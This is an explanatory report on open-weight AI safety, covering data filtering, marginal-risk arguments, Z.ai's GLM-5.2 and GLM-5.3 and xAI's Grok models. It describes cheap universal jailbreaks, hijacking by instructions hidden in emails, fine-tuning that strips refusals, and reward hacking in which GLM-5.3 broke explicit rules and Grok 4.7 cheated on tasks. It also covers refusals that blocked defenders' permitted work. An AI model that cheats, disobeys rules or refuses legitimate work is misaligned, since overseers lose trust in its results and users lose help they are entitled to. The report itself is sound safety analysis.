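The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for others. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The team then tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

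The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to evaluate each possible answer separately. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't weaken the protection, but it quickly disabled Circuit Breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

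In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much training. The team's own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run them could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues hope that finding the right text will be harder than running the training. The stand-in questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But the team didn't measure how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

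The protection fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Adding Circuit Breaking helped, but none of the models resisted an attacker who combined further training with supplied passages.

This failure may be less serious than it sounds, because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who already has the right passage could read it without a model. Human experts are also better than novices at finding and using technical documents. Casper and colleagues think models that know a subject could have the same advantage over models that don't, though they know of no direct test on large models. A model that can search the web would still reduce the value of the filter, because its user wouldn't have to find the passage.

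Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful task, so it can pick up such behaviour from almost any text.

The gpt-oss results are a reason not to assume that filtering works, even in biology. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen the full biology datasets. Once both had been trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, so OpenAI's filtering evidently left enough for gpt-oss to learn from. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in, and larger models may need fewer examples of each. It's hard to say which of these mattered because,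 as Casper and colleagues complain, developers rarely publish how much they filter.

A late-comer that downloads a filtered model and adapts it for customer service would keep the protection without having to do anything. One that continues pretraining the model on its own unfiltered web data, or distils a stronger model with strong knowledge of biology, might accidentally restore the missing knowledge. A late-comer that trains a model from scratch can't inherit the protection, but it can copy the method, because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code.

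### What else can go into the file

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems in five areas of open-weight safety. They also checked the documentation of ten popular model families released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organisation. The table lists each kind of work, the number of families whose documentation reported it, and what a later developer would get from the weights.

| Area | What comes with the weights | Reported by, of ten |
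|---|---|---|
| Choosing safer training data | Missing knowledge, where filtering works | 6 |
| Training against tampering | Some resistance, which attackers soon overcome | 0 |
| Testing altered versions | Nothing, because each new model needs its own tests | 1 |
| Releasing in stages | Nothing, because this is a company's decision | 0 |
| Tracing a model's origin | A hidden marker, which later training may erase | 0 |

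Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions. DeepSeek's documentation for R1 mentioned none of the five. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may do such work without describing it. The survey also dates from October 2025, and Z.ai has since released weights in stages.

Some developers also publish separate filter models that check prompts and answers, such as Alibaba's for Qwen and IBM's for Granite. A careful late-comer can run such a filter and get a system-level safeguard for very little work, but an attacker will leave it off. Much of the safety learning that earlier developers give away similarly helps late-comers that want a safe product but does little to stop people who don't.

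A developer could keep more control by releasing only part of a model and running the rest on its own servers. But users would depend on the developer's service and have to communicate with it for every token, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues discuss partial release as a step before full release, not a substitute for it.

### Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4

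Meta's releases in 2026 are the clearest recent test of whether other Western developers follow OpenAI's example. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. According to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*, Meta trained it mainly on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark, using the full probabilities Muse Spark gave each possible next token. That should pass on refusals better than training on text alone, if some of the training prompts warrant refusal. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta evaluated Glimmer under its own safety framework for open-weight models.

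Muse Spark Open, which followed on 15 October, is a more serious case because it is far larger, with 816 billion parameters. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the open version had extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails.

That training has to make up for the loss of protections available on a hosted service. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the original hosted model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before safeguards. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable with several layers of protection. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates the risk of a related version "moderate or lower", but that rating applies to a chat service inside Meta AI.

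These ratings can't simply carry over to the open model, because it is based on a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and users can run it without any of the protections on Meta's servers. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even a maliciously trained copy would stay below its High capability threshold. If Muse Spark Open is as capable in biology as the original, Meta would need a different justification, such as evidence that its filtering or extra training survives a determined attack. Meta says its framework covers both open and closed releases, so it should have had to assess this.

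TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* cites Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta released Muse Spark Open only after it had a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

The French company Mistral recently released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. TechCentral.ie describes it as a challenge to Chinese dominance in open-weight models but reports nothing about safety testing, so Large 4 is not evidence for or against the spread of OpenAI's kind of worst-case test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

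### If every release is marginal

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly on the grounds of *marginal risk*, arguing that releasing a model does little harm if people can already download one that is about as dangerous. This is reasonable for a single release. An attacker who could use Kimi K2 gains little from a similar American model, while researchers and small companies lose something if OpenAI keeps it private.

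However, the argument depends on a sound comparison, and two models with similar average scores may differ in one dangerous skill. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to its open rivals on most biology tests, but significantly better than all of them at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues also mention that one model may be easier to fine-tune or run than another.

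Comparisons with closed models need even more care. In biology, OpenAI compared against a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get from the public service through jailbreaks. But *Public Safety*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that the protections around closed models may add significant security. To the extent that they do, an open model as capable as o3 gives attackers help they could not get from the public service.

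A bigger problem appears when developers use the argument one after another. Let $c_n$ be the capability of the best public model after $n$ releases, and suppose that each developer releases a model only if it improves on the last one by at most a small amount $\delta$. Then

$$c_{n+1} \le c_n + \delta \quad\text{and so}\quad c_n \le c_0 + n\delta$$

The limit on the right rises with every release. If a dangerous level is 20 points above today's best public model and each release adds 4 points, the fifth release reaches it, even though each of the five developers could truthfully say that it had added little.

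Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their own case had an absolute limit, the High threshold. Özcan and colleagues nevertheless call the approach a "moving target" set by a company's internal framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

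The public baseline has risen since then. None of the models in OpenAI's 2025 cyber tests could get through even the easy simulated networks without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed one full attack in the British and American institutes' simulation. The simulations differ, so the results don't measure progress exactly, but a developer that uses K3 as its baseline can release a much more capable model than OpenAI could without exceeding what is already public.

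Meta already advertises its model by comparing it with Chinese rivals. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model competes with Kimi K3, Qwen and GLM. On one coding test in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and K3 85, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta could use such figures to argue that its release adds little risk, whether or not it did so here.

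A fixed threshold would stop this drift, but only among developers that keep to it. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive once one company has released a dangerous model, because the others can then fairly say that their own restraint would achieve little. The least cautious developer ends up setting the standard for everyone who relies on that argument. If that developer is a late-comer that skipped the tests, its release can weaken safety practice at the companies it was catching up with.

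## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released two open-weight models in the summer of 2026. It published GLM-5.2 in June without any safety results. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was better at attacking software than the company had expected. The two models share a base and came out about ten weeks apart, so comparing them shows how quickly and how much a late-comer's safety practice can change.

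Z.ai is small compared with the US companies it follows, although investors have given it plenty of money. According to CAISI, its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Its market value was $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI then tested how the model responds to attempts to misuse or hijack it.

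| Test | Set-up | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests that state a harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them either way |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered more often and in more detail than US models |
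| Hijacking with known attacks | The best of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software that keeps refining an attack against one model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

The biology test measures only whether a model answers and how much detail it gives. A detailed but wrong answer counts as a failure to refuse, so the result doesn't show how useful GLM-5.2 would be to someone planning an attack.

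GLM-5.2 withstood public attacks better than attacks that CAISI's software had developed for it. None of the public hijacking attacks worked, and public jailbreaks often made its replies to malicious requests less detailed. One would expect this pattern from a developer that had collected known attacks and trained its model to withstand them. DeepSeek evidently hadn't done this with V4 Pro.

Z.ai also had a commercial reason to protect its model from hijacking. It sells GLM mainly for programming and for long tasks with software tools, and few companies would want an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Refusing questions about biology doesn't attract these customers. This might explain why the model did better on hijacking than on biology, but Z.ai reported no results of its own for agent security or safeguards, so it is hard to tell how far it intended either result.

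### Why SaferAI found no refusals

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, reached an apparently contradictory result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmless and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it.

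For cyberattacks, the wording of the tasks explains most of the difference. CAISI wrote each of its 30 requests to clearly state a malicious or unauthorised purpose. In its exploit-development tasks, which state no such purpose, the model receives flawed software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A security researcher might do the same to find out how urgent a repair is. SaferAI's cyber tasks were probably of this kind. If so, the two organisations agree that GLM-5.2 usually refused requests that stated a criminal purpose but helped with similar technical work when none was stated.

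The biology results are harder to reconcile, because GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive questions but none of SaferAI's tasks. SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have been milder, but CAISI keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

Test results also depend on how testers access a model, which especially affects the comparison with Claude. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without filters and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. Claude normally runs behind Anthropic's classifiers, so the refusals SaferAI saw may have come from the classifiers as much as from the model. CAISI's capability tests support this explanation, as the tests of Kimi K3 did. With system-level safeguards off, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview (which Anthropic restricts to selected partners) scored between 38% and 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

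By June, Z.ai had a model that refused openly malicious cyber requests and resisted known hijacking attacks, but the company lacked protection outside the model against exploit work that looks legitimate.

Moving that protection into the weights would be difficult because a defender's exploit request can be identical to an attacker's. A US company can at least check who the customer is. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse all exploit work, the model would have refused defenders as well.

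Guardrails can also hinder defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on US models had blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. His objection seems strongest for organisations that can't repair their systems quickly. Hugging Face could run the model itself, but most victims of an attack have neither the staff nor the hardware to do so.

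### Promises and frameworks that Z.ai could use

Z.ai delivered less with GLM-5.2 than it had promised in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul under the name Zhipu AI. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

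According to The Next Web, Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 more than a year after that deadline. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, published similar safety commitments, which include setting up safety teams and red-teaming models. The commitments give developers a reasonable list of tasks, but they don't specify which test results should stop a release.

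Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework comes much closer to doing that. It sets early-warning thresholds, called yellow lines, and intolerable ones, called red lines. Under the framework, a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use a model that crosses a yellow line, and suspend development or deployment if the model crosses a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied this scheme to existing models and found that none had yet crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

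When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it could have used a detailed Chinese framework as well as the published frameworks of US companies, but it was under no outside pressure to do so. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cyberspace or biology. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly didn't cover open models.

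### How GLM-5.3 became better at cyberattacks

Two months later, Z.ai had a stronger reason to act. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The card gives these results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
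|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploits completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent", which is only partly right. The company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, as Axios notes. It didn't intend exploit-building to improve so much, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the two skills are closely related, because a model usually has to trigger a flaw to confirm that it is real, and triggering a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. A company that rewards a model for finding flaws should therefore expect some improvement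 in exploiting them.

According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Z.ai needed more practice environments to train the model than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them and, in some cases, the reward signals too. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable before scoring the model's attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's result only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched task or an unfinished solution. A developer that can check its rewards this carefully has the technical skill to run safety tests.

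The size of the change matters for any late-comer that wants to rely on earlier evaluations. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the AI security testing company Irregular, GLM-5.2 completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often made early progress. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was only about five weeks old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but it was already a poor guide to what someone could do with a further-trained version of the same base model.

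The teacher models may also have contributed. Anthropic dates Z.ai's alleged distillation of Claude to June and July, just before the release.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would keep the weights private for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's cyber abilities, in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing security flaws and offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model. By Z.ai's count, its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity.

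Much of this resembles what US companies did earlier in the year. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar model. They found over 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai may have learned of this approach from Anthropic's announcements. The main difference is that US companies still restrict who can use their strongest cyber functions, while Z.ai planned from the start to release its model's weights after two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after that.

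Z.ai released the weights on 28 August under a new licence, described in Cornelißen's (2026) article *GLM-5.3* on a German technology site. Most people may use, change and sell the model freely. But companies that sell access to AI models must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if they and their affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

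This clause applies to the largest cloud companies. Reviewing their safeguards might do some good because they could offer GLM-5.3 to very many customers, but they are also the companies best able to check customers and filter requests without Z.ai's help. The clause doesn't require a review of smaller hosts or of anyone who runs the model privately, including an attacker. It probably matters more for Z.ai's bargaining position with large cloud companies than for preventing misuse.

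The company also applied its precautions unevenly. A day before releasing the full model's weights, it released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller, 320-billion-parameter version, under the standard MIT licence, which has no review clause. It had already offered this model to the public through outside platforms under the name Ox Alpha. Anthropic's tests suggest that the smaller version is not harmless, though Z.ai's approach would have been consistent if the company had thought it was.

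### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and compared it with Mythos Preview. The two models did about equally well. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the results as 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 in 410 for Mythos Preview, or 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

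$$\sqrt{\frac{0.122 \times 0.878}{410} + \frac{0.137 \times 0.863}{410}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The actual difference was only 1.5 points, so the test can't show which model is better. The uncertainty is larger in practice, because ExploitBench has 41 tasks and the attempts must have included many repeats.

Results were similar in Anthropic's internal test of whether models could take full control of a program. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos on 6%, while GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

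The researchers also had the model look for unknown flaws in real software, on isolated machines. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took about a day of computing and less than an hour of human attention. GLM-5.3-Flash, the version without a review clause, turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by skilled researchers, so they don't show how often a beginner would succeed.

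GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to weaken. When nobody had tampered with them, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model without "meaningful safeguards". That is a fair comment on how well the safeguards hold, but it doesn't mean that Z.ai did no refusal training. Their attacks failed against Claude, but they tested Claude with Anthropic's protections around it and GLM-5.3 in the form anyone can download.

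Anthropic is also a competitor. It sells access to closed models, is considering a stock-market listing, and has accused Z.ai of copying Claude. A report that presents open weights as dangerous suits its business. The report's capability results are still believable, because other testers found much the same. In September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar gap of four to seven months for earlier open models. Z.ai's own figures also show exploit scores more than doubling.

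In Irregular's tests, published in late October, the model refused none of the offensive tasks, as SaferAI had found with GLM-5.2. It also broke explicit rules, a problem that better refusals wouldn't solve. In one test, the researchers told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Another test, which had no such rule, involved finding flaws in open-source code. Code that the model had rebuilt from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in that test, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

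Irregular calls this reward hacking. It happened even though Z.ai had studied reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it. Checking that a grader recognises correct solutions doesn't help if the model reaches a correct solution in a forbidden way. Z.ai had learned to protect its scores from one kind of cheating, but this didn't produce a model that reliably follows instructions. US developers have similar trouble. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that agents at US companies had escaped their operators' control, while there was no evidence of Chinese agents doing so.

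### Learning or its outward form

Z.ai's conduct offers some evidence of real learning. CAISI notes that the company reported no results on cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3 it reported three, and said publicly that the results had surprised it. It then delayed a product that its reputation among programmers depended on. Cornelißen considers the delay the real news, since Z.ai normally relies on releasing models quickly. Z.ai has also reported flaws to software maintainers, and each one they repair as a result makes attacks harder, whatever Z.ai's motives.

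A company may also have other reasons to announce that its model is dangerously good at hacking. Such an announcement advertises the model's ability, and US companies that have made similar announcements face the same suspicion. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and co-founder Tang Jie described the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The US government seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models at the time, which gave Z.ai a reason to look careful.

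Z.ai's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to look at whether the delay could have changed the decision to release the weights. Z.ai set the approximate length of the delay in advance and didn't publicly specify a test result that would make it keep the weights private. A safety framework exists largely to set such a condition before a company has a finished product to sell. Without that condition, two weeks of testing can improve a model's refusals but is unlikely to prevent its release.

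Two weeks isn't a trivial delay, since OpenAI paused some training for that long before GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI could still change its safeguards after the release, while Z.ai had only until 28 August to find a serious problem.

It is also unclear what the extra work achieved. The model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks, but none measures refusals or resistance to misuse. Z.ai could have tested the model before and after the hardening and published both results. It could also have run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI published for gpt-oss. Z.ai had already shown the skills needed for both tests when it trained GLM-5.3. The results might have been unfavorable, because refusal training is easy to undo.

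One defence of Z.ai is that GLM-5.3 is too large for most attackers to run. Even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and the full one about 1,500. Cornelißen argues that anyone with such hardware could instead have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release makes less difference to attackers than the headlines suggest. But a commercial provider can refuse requests or close the account. The defence is also weaker for the Flash version, which is less than half the size.

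Z.ai seems to have learned to look for dangerous capabilities and warn people about them, which it hadn't visibly done in June. It hadn't yet shown that a bad result would stop a release. Withholding a model over a bad result would cost Z.ai more than Anthropic or OpenAI, because those companies can restrict a model and still charge selected customers for it, while Z.ai competes largely by giving its weights away. The model was downloaded about 410,000 times in a month, according to its Hugging Face page.

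## xAI, a late-comer with access to the knowledge

A late-comer might do little safety work because it doesn't know how, or because it has little to gain. These reasons are hard to tell apart at Z.ai, but easier at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI started in 2023 with a founding team hired largely from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other established laboratories. It recruits from the same pool as those laboratories and falls under the same laws. If its models are still less safe, lack of access to knowledge is an unlikely reason.

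xAI has clearly read the published work. For its refusal training, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) cites published methods, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment. It tests its agents with AgentHarm, which asks them to carry out crimes such as fraud, and AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hijacking. Outside researchers built both and anyone can use them. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create two other tests that the company uses.

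### Grok 4 and the missing model card

Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that he rated it above nearly all graduate students in every subject. The hour-long presentation did not mention that Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

xAI also released the model without a model card (or system card), the report in which a developer describes its safety tests. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the company had signed the same commitments as Z.ai, which include being open about risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even DeepSeek published such information. He joked that DeepSeek-R1 at least sometimes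 needs a jailbreak, as Futurism reports.

Both critics work for competitors, but Hendrycks largely conceded their point in defending xAI. He replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. If Hendrycks was right, xAI already had results in July and could have published them with little extra work, so neither ignorance nor lack of time explains the delay very well.

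The antisemitic posts are more ambiguous. xAI blamed the instructions it gave the model before each conversation, and changed them. But Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, relays Ian Bicking's objection that other companies' models don't turn to racism after a small change of instructions. That suggests xAI trained the model itself less carefully. The same may be true of another fault Marks noted, that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for what its maker thought. The company again changed the instructions, and published them.

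### Frameworks and the sexualised images

xAI's documentation has improved since. Its risk management framework, which it had published as a draft in February 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorts the behaviours to test into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with harmful uses. It also draws on standards from NIST and the Frontier Model Forum.

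The newer framework is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. That law requires large developers to publish such a framework. xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, though not the rest. So xAI published at least some of its safety documents when a law required them, as one would expect of a company that knew how to write them but had lacked a reason to.

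The affair over sexualised images supports the same conclusion. Around the New Year of 2026, users of X had Grok digitally undress real people in photographs, mostly women and in some cases children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

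xAI already had experience with filtering. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) describes filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material, among other things. The card covers a text model, and its list of filtered subjects doesn't include undressing adults, so the image tools may have needed new work. Still, xAI announced restrictions within about two weeks of the outcry, which suggests that engineering was not the main obstacle.

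### Grok 4.5 in xAI's tests and in FAR.AI's

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a model card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (the company now also uses the name SpaceXAI, after SpaceX bought it). The card followed five days later. For Grok 4.6, xAI dated the card 12 August, the day of the release, and corrected several of the safety results on 17 August, as the changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records. Over about a year, then, the delay shrank from six weeks to nothing.

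xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) also describes stronger protections than a reader of the 2025 criticism would expect. The company trains the model to refuse, gives it cautious instructions, and may add filters for weapons, self-harm, child abuse and cyberattacks. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests. Under jailbreak attacks it complied with only 0.73% of the requests it should have refused.

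Two weeks later, FAR.AI published a very different result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, used software to recombine them into new attacks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

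A jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and the researchers didn't try every kind of attack.

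Both sets of results can be correct, because an average over many attacks says little about the best one. Suppose a company tests 500 jailbreaks, of which three succeed 90% of the time and the rest never do. The average rate of compliance is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.9}{500} = 0.54\%$$

which is lower than xAI's figure. But someone who tries the jailbreaks in random order will find a reliable one after about 125 attempts on average, and software can make those attempts cheaply. xAI's test would tell an ordinary customer how often jailbreaks work overall, while FAR.AI's is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

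FAR.AI argues that the weakness is a choice, because every successful attack is of a known type that other companies already counter with publicly described defences. This is probably too strong. On the same page, FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and a team can read how a layered defence works long before it can run one well. Some of what xAI lacks may be tacit knowledge, but a well-funded company can hire people who have it, so the difference still depends partly on what xAI chose to spend money on.

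In its model card, xAI advertises "non-intrusive safeguards" and promises never to restrict a legitimate use or quietly pass a request to a weaker model. The card reports a score of 80.4% for Grok 4.5 on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, and 0% for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused every task. Some customers will prefer the model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. xAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep its safeguards light, apart from any wish to save time or money.

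xAI can still repair a model after release, as The Next Web notes of closed developers in general, and there are signs that it has improved. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), xAI reports that Grok 4.6 did best of the models that the company LatchBio tested at refusing disguised hazardous tasks in biology while completing routine work. That is a hard combination, and the test came from outside. But a company naturally publicises its good results, and a disguised request isn't the same as a jailbreak, so it doesn't settle whether the weaknesses that FAR.AI found are gone.

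Grok's habit of cheating is harder to explain by incentives. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 50.9% for the newer Grok 4.7, compared with 4.1% for two Claude models and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers who pay an agent to write software don't want it to fake the result, so xAI has a strong incentive to prevent this. That it hasn't done so suggests the company lacks the know-how.

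### Two comparisons across developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to existential safety. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, collected evidence until 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from a year earlier.

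| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 |

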